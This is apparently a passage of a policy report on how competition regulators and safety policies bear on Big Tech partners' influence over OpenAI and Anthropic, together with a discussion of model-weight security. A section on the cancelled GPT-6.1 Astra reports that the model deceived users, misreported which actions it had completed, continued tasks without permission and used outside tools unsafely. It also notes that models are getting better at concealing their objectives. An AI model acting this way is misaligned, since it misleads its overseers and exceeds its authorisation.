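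The CMA judged Microsoft "an influential actor, rather than a driver" in the events of November 2023. It accepted that Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's support. But OpenAI's executives and staff had also put pressure on the board, and Microsoft had little direct contact with the directors. The CMA also thought Microsoft did not play a decisive part in choosing the new board. It had read internal documents from both companies, but it reached these conclusions a year before the main witnesses testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit.

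The CMA concluded that Microsoft could use its control of OpenAI's compute to exert "significant pressure", which might affect OpenAI's incentives to act independently. Microsoft's position had already limited OpenAI's ability to sell its models and to work with companies that used other clouds. In early 2023, for example, OpenAI consulted Microsoft about working with a software company that competed with a Microsoft product, and the collaboration did not go ahead. The CMA redacted most of the details from its published decision to protect commercial secrets, so outsiders cannot judge how much pressure Microsoft applied.

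There was also evidence of OpenAI's independence. It had raised money from other investors, and in January 2025 Microsoft had relaxed its exclusive right to supply new compute. OpenAI had made a deal with Apple, which Microsoft seems to have accepted. The CMA gave particular weight to the change on compute, so it might have reached a different decision a few months earlier.

OpenAI's account of its relationship with Microsoft changed during the inquiry. It first told the CMA that Microsoft had neither material influence nor control, and that OpenAI alone decided how to divide its resources between research, safety work and products. In September 2024, while the two companies were negotiating over OpenAI's reorganisation, it told the CMA that Microsoft had a hold over five critical inputs and gave examples of Microsoft using it. Each account suited OpenAI at the time. Nothing in the published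 decision contradicts OpenAI's claim to control its own safety budget, but the CMA was not testing that claim.

According to ITPro's *The CMA just dropped its probe into the Microsoft–OpenAI deal*, Joel Bamford, the CMA official who signed the decision, warned that it concerned only the agency's power to review the deal and did not clear the partnership of competition concerns.

### Amazon, Google and Anthropic

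The answer was much clearer for Google's partnership with Anthropic. According to the CMA's *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), Google held only non-voting shares and had no right to a board seat. A side letter first signed in October 2022 gave Google the right to consult and advise Anthropic's managers on significant business issues, but other investors had the same or similar rights, and their interests might differ from Google's.

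The CMA also read a large number of internal documents and found no evidence that Anthropic was deferring to Google's interests when it set its commercial policy. The two companies were in frequent contact, but mostly about technical matters. Anthropic bought compute from Amazon as well as Google, and none of its agreements required Google's consent to a course of action. When the CMA asked about the Long-Term Benefit Trust, Anthropic replied that, to its knowledge, no trustee worked or had ever worked at Google.

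This is the best published evidence that a partner was not steering Anthropic, because it rests on what people at both companies wrote to one another. But it is two years old. At the time, Google had reportedly agreed to invest about $2.55 billion in Anthropic. Its investment is now about nine times as large, and Anthropic's commitments to buy Google's compute have grown even more.

The CMA's *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) lists rights for Amazon much like Google's, including a right to raise concerns about significant business issues. Amazon denied having material influence. The CMA said such rights could contribute to a finding of influence, but it did not decide whether Amazon had it because Anthropic's UK sales were too low and the two companies' combined market share was too small.

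Anthropic has grown so much since 2024 that its UK sales almost certainly exceed the threshold for merger review, which rose to £100 million in 2025. The CMA could therefore probably review a new deal that gave Amazon material influence over Anthropic for the first time, but it is probably too late to revisit the 2024 terms.

### Hiring a team can count as a merger

The Inflection decision matters most for labs whose partners might try to hire their staff. In *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024), the CMA reasoned that a business is a set of activities, which can move from one company to another even if the legal entity stays behind. It said that hiring a team with the relevant know-how might be enough to transfer a business, even without other assets.

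The CMA then cleared the deal because Inflection's chatbot had few users and competitors did not see it as much of a threat. The CMA could examine the deal partly because it counted ChatGPT as a Microsoft product, which took the combined share of UK chatbot visits above 25%.

On this reasoning, the CMA could probably have reviewed a mass move of OpenAI's staff to Microsoft in 2023. Such a review might give some help to a safety board that lost its staff to a partner. But the CMA would assess whether the move reduced competition, and it could let a partner absorb a safety team if enough rival labs remained.

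### The European Commission and Germany

Fortune (2024) reported in May that EU regulators saw no need for a formal investigation of Microsoft and OpenAI because the partnership fell short of a takeover. In June, Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, said that Microsoft had not acquired control of OpenAI on a lasting basis. The Commission would instead examine whether the exclusive terms in their agreement harmed rivals, a question about conduct that does not depend on control.

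EU merger law requires lasting control, so it is poorly suited to detecting what happened in November 2023. Microsoft's job offer helped defeat OpenAI's board within five days, but it gave Microsoft no continuing right to decide anything.

Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, applies a lower test, based on whether an investor has gained competitively significant influence. On 15 November 2023, two days before OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, it announced that Microsoft had probably gained such influence with its 2019 investment, but that German merger law did not apply because OpenAI had no substantial business in Germany at the time. The authority said it might look again if Microsoft's influence increased.

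The British and German cases failed for much the same reason. A lab needs a partner most when it is young and has no sales, but merger law generally does not cover companies with no sales. Microsoft had already had influence over OpenAI for several years by the time OpenAI was important enough to attract regulators' attention.

The European Commission also regarded the Inflection hiring as a merger, but the deal was too small for it to review without a request from member states. Seven countries made requests, then withdrew them after the EU's top court limited the practice in September 2024. Germany's Bundeskartellamt agreed that merger control could cover such a deal, but Inflection did too little business in Germany for the authority to review this one.

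### What the Federal Trade Commission found in the contracts

The FTC sent out its 6(b) orders in January 2024, and its staff published their findings a year later. The study gives more detail than the European decisions about how partners can affect a lab's everyday choices, but it doesn't classify any partner's level of influence.

Partners benefit from the labs' sales through their large stakes. Press reports cited by FTC staff said that each partnership also shared revenue, including revenue from the labs' own services. Microsoft's share of OpenAI's profits was reportedly capped at $92 billion at the time. A partner with a revenue share loses income as soon as a lab postpones a product, even if the delay does not change the value of its stake.

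At least one partnership let the cloud company's executives consult with or advise the lab, and at least one gave the partner advance notice of important decisions. The staff said that partners varied in how much they used these rights. The staff also noted that Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of Inflection, sat on the boards of both Microsoft and OpenAI for more than three years, until 2023. Microsoft therefore shared a director with OpenAI's nonprofit even though it never used its right to appoint one.

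The term most relevant to safety is what the staff called parity. In at least one partnership, the lab had to keep the models on its partner's cloud as good as those on its own service, and could not release a new model itself before launching it on the partner's cloud. A lab bound by such a term could still hold a model back entirely. But if it wanted to offer a risky model only through its own service for the first two months, to watch for misuse, the term could force it to choose between a wider launch and no launch. The staff did not say which lab had accepted the term or whether it included an exception for safety.

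The staff used the term "circular spending" for investment money that returns to partners as cloud spending, and suggested that partners might use it to limit their possible losses. They cited press reports that Anthropic had committed to spend at least $4 billion on cloud services from Amazon, which had invested $8 billion, and at least $3 billion on those from Google, which was more than Google had invested. One partner wrote that if its lab could not pay, it could rent the computing capacity to others or use it itself. Such a partner would have less to lose from a serious dispute with its lab than the size of its investment suggests.

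Partners also learned a great deal about how to build models. At least one saw its partnership as a "bridge" until its own models could compete. At least one had access to its lab's model outputs and planned to train its own models on them. Some companies placed engineers inside each other's teams, which one of them called "the primary vehicle" for passing on technology. Satya Nadella said in November 2023 that if OpenAI disappeared, "we have all of the rights to continue the innovation".

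In return, the labs got discounts on computing that were sometimes much larger than publicly advertised ones, and the partners' engineers helped them fix faults. The study therefore supports the idea that labs accepted partners' terms because the exchange was valuable. It also supports the idea that they had few alternatives.

In a section on "areas to watch", the staff warned that partnerships might make it harder for labs to switch clouds. For example, changes to OpenAI's public code suggest that it was still moving its services to Azure 17 months after agreeing to do so. The staff also warned that partnerships might leave other developers short of chips and skilled people.

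### Two commissioners object

The FTC's two Republican commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, supported publishing the study but dissented from the section containing its predictions. In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2025) argued that a quick study of three partnerships could not support broad conclusions about the industry, or even about the partnerships themselves. He advised people to skip the section or read it with "tremendous skepticism". He did not object to the study's account of the contract terms, and he praised the staff for bringing those to light.

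Ferguson also wanted the FTC to make sure the big technology companies did not control AI developers to weaken competition from them. He therefore shared some of the staff's concern about control and disagreed with them mainly about how much they could prove. He became the agency's chairman three days later.

Holyoak (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, wondered whether agreements between cloud companies and labs might contain conditions or design requirements that restrict free speech in consumer products, a question the staff had not studied. She gave no example. But if a partner can use a contract to shape what a model says, it could also use one to require safeguards or to ask the lab to relax them.

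### The Google search case and the cloud inquiries

A US antitrust case came closer than any merger review to breaking up one of these partnerships. After Judge Amit Mehta ruled in 2024 that Google had an illegal monopoly in online search, the Justice Department proposed making Google sell its stakes in AI companies, including Anthropic. Anthropic objected that a forced sale would make it harder to raise capital. In March 2025 the department dropped the demand and asked instead for advance notice of Google's future AI investments. Mehta did not order Google to sell its Anthropic stake when he decided the remedies that September.

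The Justice Department wanted to protect competition in search, and its proposal would have removed Google, a large partner, as an Anthropic shareholder as a side effect. Anthropic's opposition is weak evidence that it depends on Google or that Google influenced its decision, because any company would dislike a court order that put billions of dollars' worth of its shares on the market at once.

Inquiries into the cloud market could affect the labs more gradually. In July 2025 a CMA inquiry group found that Amazon and Microsoft each had significant market power in UK cloud services, and recommended that the agency consider imposing special rules on them. In November 2025 the European Commission began investigating whether to impose similar rules under the Digital Markets Act. Such rules could make it cheaper to move data and easier to use several clouds at once. Ordinary businesses would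 benefit more than frontier labs, because moving data is a small part of a lab's cost of changing compute partners.

### How far the findings bear on safety

Holding back a model is a commercial decision as well as a safety one, so competition findings have some relevance here. A partner that could regularly force a lab to release models would be setting its commercial policy, and the CMA would have had reason to call that control. Its decision on OpenAI is therefore moderately good evidence that Microsoft could not dictate releases in early 2025.

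A finding of no control is much weaker evidence about a single decision than about a lab's general policy. If fear of losing Amazon's chips led Anthropic's directors to drop one delay, Amazon would have overridden the safety body on the occasion that mattered most, but would still lack the power to determine Anthropic's general policy. The CMA might count the incident as a sign of material influence, while EU law would probably not treat it as control.

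A finding of influence doesn't prove that a partner has weakened safety, because the CMA can make that finding without showing that the partner ever used its influence. All the examples in the OpenAI decision concern sales, products and compute. Microsoft could have used the same influence to ask for more testing, and nothing published from the inquiry shows whether it did.

Even a finding of control would not have protected the nonprofit's authority. The CMA would then have asked whether Microsoft's control reduced competition, for instance by keeping OpenAI's models from rival cloud companies. Microsoft could have satisfied the CMA by promising rivals fair access, without giving the nonprofit's board any more power. A partner that pushed a lab to release models sooner might even seem good for competition, since customers would get new products earlier.

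Competition law may still help safety bodies indirectly by discouraging partners from taking formal power. Reuters reported in 2024 that Microsoft gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's board to ward off antitrust scrutiny, although Microsoft said it left because of the new board's progress. US rules on reporting large acquisitions in advance generally do not cover non-voting shares, so partners have a reason to accept them other than respect for Anthropic's trust. But a partner that avoids votes and board seats may rely more on contracts, whose terms are usually secret.

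The FTC probably has the best evidence on whether partners have interfered with releases, because it ordered the companies to explain their influence over one another's decisions to launch and discontinue products. Its published study contains no example of a partner pressing a lab to release a model that the lab's safety staff wanted to delay. But FTC staff were not looking for one, and they combined or anonymised much of what they found.

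## Have labs' safety policies given way to partners' interests?

In 2022 Microsoft reportedly tested GPT-4 on the public before a safety board it shared with OpenAI had cleared the model. This is the clearest known case of a partner bypassing a lab's safety check. OpenAI and Anthropic have both loosened parts of their written safety policies since 2025, but no published evidence shows that a partner asked them to. Competition between labs explains those changes better.

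### The GPT-4 test in India

OpenAI and Microsoft set up the review process of their joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021. Microsoft said in 2023 that the companies had agreed on capability thresholds, and that a model reaching one had to be reviewed before its first release or its use in another product. It said they had applied the process to several models, including GPT-4. Unlike a charter or a trust, the board gave a partner a formal role in the lab's safety decisions.

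In April 2026 the *New Yorker* reported, based on internal documents and more than 100 interviews, that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India in 2022 without telling them. Microsoft went ahead without the board's clearance and against OpenAI's advice, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. The Decoder's *Microsoft knew the Bing bot was a little weird* dates the tests in India and Indonesia to November 2022 and argues that Microsoft knew about the chatbot's flaws from then on.

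Microsoft announced its Bing chatbot in February 2023. OpenAI had warned Microsoft about the risks of building an unreleased version of GPT-4 into a search engine, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report described in Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI*. The chatbot soon gave users false information and sometimes threatened them.

The test in India, one of the incidents behind Altman's dismissal, probably did little harm. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee who testified at the Musk trial, thought the model posed no significant risk. She still objected to the test because she wanted OpenAI to "set strong precedents" before the technology became more powerful, according to AIChief's *Musk's lawsuit puts OpenAI's safety to the test*.

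Microsoft's own wishes best explain this episode. Microsoft went ahead without the review that the process required, apparently against OpenAI's advice. Competition between labs is a weaker explanation for the test, because OpenAI launched ChatGPT only on 30 November and no other lab had a comparable chatbot on the market. Competition explains more of the hurried launch in February, when Microsoft hoped to win search users from Google.

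Microsoft already had the model and could run it in its own product without threatening to cut off OpenAI's chips or money, so OpenAI could object to the test but apparently could not stop it. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee may face the same difficulty today, because Microsoft's licence still covers OpenAI's models.

Microsoft now does more checking of its own. Its *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) describes a review of every flagship model added to its Azure OpenAI Service. This review could catch a danger that OpenAI missed. But if Microsoft alone runs it, Microsoft can also waive it, so it would not prevent another test like the one in India.

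### Murati's testimony about the safety board

The other known problem with the Deployment Safety Board came from Altman, not Microsoft. Mira Murati testified that he had told her OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the board (Peters, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*, 2026). She checked with Jason Kwon, the general counsel, and found that his account and Altman's were "not the same thing" (Shopifreaks, *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati testifies under oath*, 2026). When a lawyer asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, she said no.

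TokenFeed's *The CEO of the AI safety company allegedly lied about AI safety* reports that Murati made sure the model went through the board anyway, but it is a machine-written summary and therefore a weak source. If this account is right, the check worked only because one executive doubted the chief executive and asked a lawyer. If she had not, a false report of legal advice could have kept the model out of review without anyone changing the rules.

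The conduct of OpenAI's management best explains this episode. Microsoft sold OpenAI's models and would have gained from an earlier release, but nothing in the reported testimony suggests that it wanted to skip the review. Its role on the board might have protected the process, since Altman would have had to convince two companies that no review was necessary. But the accounts of the trial do not describe Microsoft noticing or objecting, and they call the board OpenAI's own, so it is unclear how active Microsoft still was in it. Murati testified under oath, but the court never ruled on her account, and Altman may have misunderstood his lawyers.

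### OpenAI's exception for careless rivals

OpenAI rewrote its safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, in April 2025. The policy is meant to prevent severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The new version allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

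OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* sets four conditions for using this exception. OpenAI must confirm that the risks have really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

Suppose OpenAI blocks its model from answering certain questions about making pathogens, and a rival then releases an equally capable model that answers them. OpenAI could argue that its filter now prevents very little harm, because anyone planning an attack would use the rival's model. It could then relax the filter, as long as the filter stayed stricter than the rival's. This reasoning is sound for one lab and one rival. But OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met the conditions, and if every lab had the same exception, each could cite the least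 careful lab and lower its standards to just above that lab's.

Critics of the exception included Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute. Fortune (2025) also reported criticism of OpenAI for no longer requiring tests for disinformation risks. Another outside analysis, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, concluded that the policy was not much of a commitment, partly because of how it handled the level of assurance OpenAI needs in its safeguards. It also said OpenAI had not yet worked out what to do about models that reached the highest risk level.

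Competition is the obvious explanation for the exception, since a rival's conduct triggers it. No published evidence shows that Microsoft asked for it. Microsoft would benefit if OpenAI released models sooner, but so would every other shareholder and most of OpenAI's staff.

A partner could still trigger the exception unintentionally. Microsoft builds its own models, so it can count as "another frontier AI developer". If Microsoft released a risky model, OpenAI could cite that release to justify relaxing its own safeguards, even if Microsoft had never mentioned them. There is no sign that this has happened, but the exception still matters because in 2026 OpenAI still described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks.

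### Anthropic stops promising to pause alone

Anthropic made a stronger promise than OpenAI and then withdrew it. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, set required safeguards for each level of dangerous capability. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not implement the safeguards before a model reached the next level. The 2024 version kept the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

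The third version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026. It lists the safeguards the company plans to adopt whatever other labs do. It also recommends stronger safeguards for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit" to following alone. The company promises to delay only in some situations involving a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could compress two years of past AI progress into one year.

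| Situation | Before February 2026 | Since February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is clearly ahead of all competitors | Pause if the required safeguards are not ready | Delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| Every close competitor has strong safeguards | Pause if the required safeguards are not ready | Delay until its overall protection matches theirs |
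| A close competitor has weak safeguards | Pause if the required safeguards are not ready | No promise to delay |

The last situation is probably the most likely, since several labs are usually close together and no outside body requires all of them to adopt strong safeguards. Anthropic also promises to try to match any better safeguard that a competitor introduces, if it can do so at a similar cost, but it does not necessarily promise to delay a model while it does so.

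In place of the pause, Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, normally decide whether the risks are acceptable. But if Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models are dangerous anyway, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report.

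The trust therefore gained a formal veto over some of the hardest decisions. But it has to decide case by case, with information that comes mostly from the executives who want to proceed, whereas the old policy would have set the answer in advance. The new policy is also unclear about who decides whether the argument about rivals played a major enough role to need the trust's approval.

Anthropic restored a little of its earlier caution in a July 2026 revision of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which now includes a statement that the company would "strongly consider pausing" even where it has not promised to. The trust also gained the right to approve outside reviewers and to request a review. These changes would help a trust that was already worried, but they do not oblige Anthropic to pause.

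### Why Anthropic changed its policy

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons: tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, the US government had turned towards competitiveness and away from safety rules, and one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. On the third, it cited the research organisation RAND, which judged that protecting model weights from the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible". Anthropic also argued that if careful labs paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace.

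An Anthropic executive told *TIME* more bluntly that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. None of these reasons involves a partner, but Anthropic would be unlikely to volunteer that Google or Amazon had asked for the change, so its silence is only weak evidence that they did not.

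The content of the change is better evidence, because a partner that sells Claude would mainly want to avoid pauses, while competition discourages any costly safeguard. The change affected the protection of model weights as well as pauses. For models that can automate research, Anthropic now only recommends security close to RAND's second-highest level.

No document or testimony links Anthropic's policy change to talks with Google, but the timing is consistent with a link. Anthropic signed its large compute deal with Google in March 2026, a month after it dropped its promise to stop training, so the two companies were probably already negotiating when the policy changed. A supplier about to build data centres for one customer might well prefer a customer that had not made such a promise. But Anthropic was also raising money and facing strong rivals at the time, and either could have led to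 the change.

*The Trillion-Dollar Pause* blames investors instead. It argues that Anthropic's valuation assumed revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030, so a unilateral pause would have undermined the reason for buying the shares. That pressure would have existed even if none of the investors had been Big Tech partners. This explanation is a plausible addition to Anthropic's own account, since a lab that fears losing customers to rivals will also fear disappointing its investors.

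Some insiders deny that Anthropic broke a promise. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the new version, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments. A reader replied by quoting an earlier explanation of such commitments, which said that a lab would delay "if needed" and mentioned no exception if rivals kept going.

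Anthropic had kept the legal freedom to change its policy, but many readers reasonably took the pause as a promise. Under Anthropic's rules, the board must approve any revision but only has to consult the trust.

Anthropic's policy deals with partners in one place, where it requires the Responsible Scaling Officer to review major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy. This gives Anthropic a chance to reject a supply or sales contract that would make a delay impossible. But the officer is an Anthropic employee, and because the policy no longer includes the pause, a contract is less likely to conflict with it.

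### The model that OpenAI held back

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed to meet the company's standards in alignment tests, its safety chief Saachi Jain told the *Wall Street Journal*. OpenAI had intended the model to improve on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help.

GPT‑6.1 Astra was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported which actions it had completed, according to Yang (2026) in *消息称 OpenAI 取消发布 AI 模型 GPT‑6.1 Astra*. It also continued tasks without the user's permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools and services when this was unsafe. OpenAI cancelled the release shortly before its annual developer conference, where it usually presents new products, so the decision had a visible downside for the company.

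Microsoft and Amazon had money at stake as investors and suppliers, and Microsoft also sells OpenAI's models. If partners routinely forced releases through, this release would probably have gone ahead. There is no published account of either company objecting, asking for the cancellation or knowing about it beforehand.

OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is a good counterexample to the claim that a dependent lab cannot hold back a model, but it is not a hard test, because OpenAI's partners had other new models to sell. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) notes that OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more models, Sol and Luna, a week before the cancellation. Customers also did not have to wait long for a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November.

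The faults also gave OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon commercial reasons not to sell such a model. Companies that use an AI agent to write software do not want one that lies about finishing the work or uses services without permission. A harder case would be a model that worked very well for customers but made it easier for a few people to build weapons.

OpenAI's management seems to have made the decision. Press accounts attribute it to the company's own tests and standards, and *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) gives the same reason, citing the *New York Times*. None of these accounts reports that the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee had to use its power to stop a release. The episode is therefore better evidence of what OpenAI's executives were willing to do than of what the committee could force them to do.

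Executives may also have found restraint easier that month because Dario Amodei had called for the whole industry to slow the development of frontier models, and Altman and Elon Musk had agreed with him. A lab loses less by delaying if it expects its rivals to be cautious, which is consistent with competition being the main source of pressure.

### What Anthropic tells investors about costly safety decisions

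Anthropic tells investors in its prospectus that it decides on development and deployment case by case, and that its assessments may lead it to delay a release, restrict access or withhold a model from general use, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026). This disclosure makes it harder for investors to claim later that Anthropic never warned them a model might be late. A red team studies whether each model could help cyberattackers, and a safety and risk committee of the board helps with oversight.

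Anthropic reserved the right to delay but did not promise to use it. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety because it wants to sound like a normal company. A company selling shares has a reason to do this, so the prospectus may understate what its directors would give up, though it may equally be accurate.

Anthropic told investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. It also warned that its models were getting better at concealing their objectives, which might make it harder to measure how well they follow human intentions. If that happened, the board would have less evidence from tests to justify a delay.

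The experts quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) thought Anthropic had wide leeway to decide whether it was serving the public. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said the real test would come when public benefit became costly. She expected pressure from competitors, including Chinese developers of open models with fewer restrictions, and asked whether Anthropic and OpenAI would then rethink their guardrails. The costliest stand Anthropic described in the prospectus was its refusal of terms set by the Pentagon, a government customer rather than a partner.

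Amazon and Google probably cannot sue to make the trustees pay more attention to profit. Sharma explains that under the trust agreement Anthropic filed with the prospectus, outside shareholders can sue to enforce its terms only if they have held at least 10% of certain voting power for a year. The two partners' shares carry no general votes, so they seem not to count toward that threshold. This largely removes an option that the 2023 design had left open.

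Sharma suggests that before a board approves a launch, it should ask what a 90-day delay would cost. Anthropic could afford such a delay. Its contractual commitments come to about $17 billion for 90 days, a small part of the cash it held even before the listing, and customers would keep paying for older models.

A delay would still lose Anthropic some customers and might lower its share price. Partners add to the cost because the minimum payments continue whether or not a new model is ready, but customers, shareholders and staff would probably put more pressure on the company than partners would.

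Anthropic made its safeguards less intrusive for customers in the weeks before it filed the prospectus. In September it said its new models would interrupt medical and biology questions 85% less often, and that some users would see about 60% fewer cybersecurity interruptions, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Meanwhile, OpenAI warned that GPT-6 Astra's safeguards might stop legitimate work.

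Fewer interruptions do not necessarily mean weaker protection, since a more accurate filter also blocks fewer harmless requests. Customers had reason to want the change, and Anthropic had reason to please them before selling shares. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell Claude and would have welcomed the change, but there is no evidence that any of them asked for it.

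## Do big-tech partners make a lab's models more secure?

A lab that rents computing from Amazon, Google or Microsoft also benefits from their guards, engineers and security hardware, which can help keep out criminals and foreign spies. But the lab puts copies of its models on machines that the partner owns, so it has to trust the partner with them.

### Why a stolen model is a safety problem

A thief who copied a frontier model's weights would avoid the cost of training it and pay only to run it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model cost less than half a cent for about 750 words.

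The thief would also escape most of the lab's safeguards, because the filters and account checks run on the lab's own systems and the thief could retrain the model to stop refusing dangerous requests. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for example, have identical weights, according to the security blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic sells Fable 5 to the public with extra filters and gives Mythos 5, which is very good at hacking, only to selected organisations. Anyone who stole Fable 5's weights would therefore have Mythos 5 too.

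A safety board that blocks a release cannot recall stolen copies of the model's weights, even if the lab always obeys the board. Theft could also make labs less cautious. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that a foreign rival could erase years of technological advantage by stealing weights, which would intensify the race between countries.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed public case of weight theft up to December 2025. RAND counted one or arguably two leaks of leading models, from Meta and the French lab Mistral. Neither leak required a break-in. Meta had shared its model with outside researchers, and Mistral had given a copy to an early-access customer, whose employee it blamed for the leak.

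### Five levels of security

Some governments spend more on hacking than most start-ups are worth. RAND reports that the US Defense Department budgeted at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020, and that North Korea allegedly spends $400 million to $800 million a year. A state would spend only a small part of its budget on any one lab, but it can reuse tools it developed for earlier targets, and a young company would have to defend everything at once.

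RAND interviewed 32 experts and defined five security levels by the attackers each should stop. The table lists some of the measures each level requires.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Ordinary cloud services, logins with a second proof of identity |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
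| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Few approved ways to use the weights, two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware that protects weights in use, vetting of investors, four layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weight storage cut off from outside networks, eight layers |

The experts largely agreed about security levels SL1 and SL2 but not about the higher levels. Some thought SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. In 2024, RAND judged that SL5 was not yet achievable and expected that reaching it would require help from national security agencies.

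Money alone won't close this gap quickly, even for a lab as rich as Anthropic. RAND warned that some of the measures, such as rethinking how data centres are built, could take years. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first draft of requirements for data centres that could resist top state attackers, appeared only in May 2026. It draws on US rules for rooms that hold classified material.

### Where labs and cloud companies stand

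In May 2025, Anthropic introduced security measures to protect its model weights from non-state attackers, as part of its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard. In the policy text quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Anthropic promises strong protection against most attempts by criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and its own employees, and by state programmes that do not specifically target the company, which is close to SL3.

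Google DeepMind said in 2025 that it had put SL2 security in place, as its safety policy recommended. Its parent company, Google, is a hyperscaler with its own data centres, so a lab can belong to a hyperscaler and still promise less security than Anthropic did. Google's actual security may be better than the level it claimed.

*Closing the AI Security Gap* judges that frontier labs were broadly at SL3 by mid-2026, and considers this too low for models that could give attackers serious help. In August, Anthropic acknowledged that it could not withstand states using new methods of attack and said that no other frontier developer could either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that some developers had made no public security commitments, and that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers.

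Outsiders can check little of this. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* lists ten controls on the company's model weights, including limits on outgoing data and a rule that two people must approve access, but it redacts the caveats on six of them. The redactions keep useful information from attackers, but also from anyone trying to judge whether the controls work.

### What a hyperscaler adds

Ordinary cloud hosting gives a lab a basic level of security. RAND lists cloud providers' data centres among the measures for SL1, and thinks organisations at that level are better off relying on existing security products than building their own. Moving weights into data centres also takes them off less secure machines. In the talk *Security*, Lisa Thiergart said that some labs still kept weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though she expected this to become rarer.

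The higher levels require measures that a tenant cannot easily take. At SL4, a lab can no longer rely on software or general-purpose hardware for its most critical protections, which may mean changing how the data centre is set up. Amazon has designed its Nitro servers so that its own staff have no technical means of reading customers' data. The security firm NCC Group reviewed the design and found no gaps that would undermine this claim. A start-up renting data-centre space could not have built such a system on its own.

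Confidential computing would go further by protecting weights while they are in use. A lab can encrypt weights on a disk or in transit, but a chip normally has to decrypt them to use them. With confidential computing, the weights are decrypted only inside a protected part of the hardware, and the lab releases the key only after the hardware proves which software is running. An operator who copied the machine's memory would get only encrypted data. The experts RAND interviewed overwhelmingly agreed that this would be a major improvement, but it was not ready for everyday use in mid-2024.

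Hyperscalers also see many more attacks than a lab does. Google was a target of Operation Aurora, a 2009 hacking campaign against more than two dozen companies, and its security teams have tracked state hackers ever since. A lab can get some of this knowledge without becoming a cloud customer, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft belong to the Frontier Model Forum alongside Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. In *The AI Security Landscape*, published by the forum, its director described security as part of the forum's work.

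At a White House meeting in August 2021, Microsoft promised $20 billion for security over five years and Google promised $10 billion. Microsoft's pledge averaged $4 billion a year, slightly more than the Pentagon's minimum cyber operations budget for 2020, but it had to cover all of the company's products.

Large teams matter more as attackers speed up. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that the time from the discovery of a software flaw to a confirmed way to exploit it fell from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours in 2026. A company with engineers on duty around the world has a better chance of fixing a flaw that fast.

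### Microsoft's 2023 breach

In May and June 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese government read the email of more than 500 people at 22 organisations through Microsoft's cloud. The victims included the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China, and the hackers took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of government and industry experts, concluded in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) that the breach "was preventable and should never have occurred".

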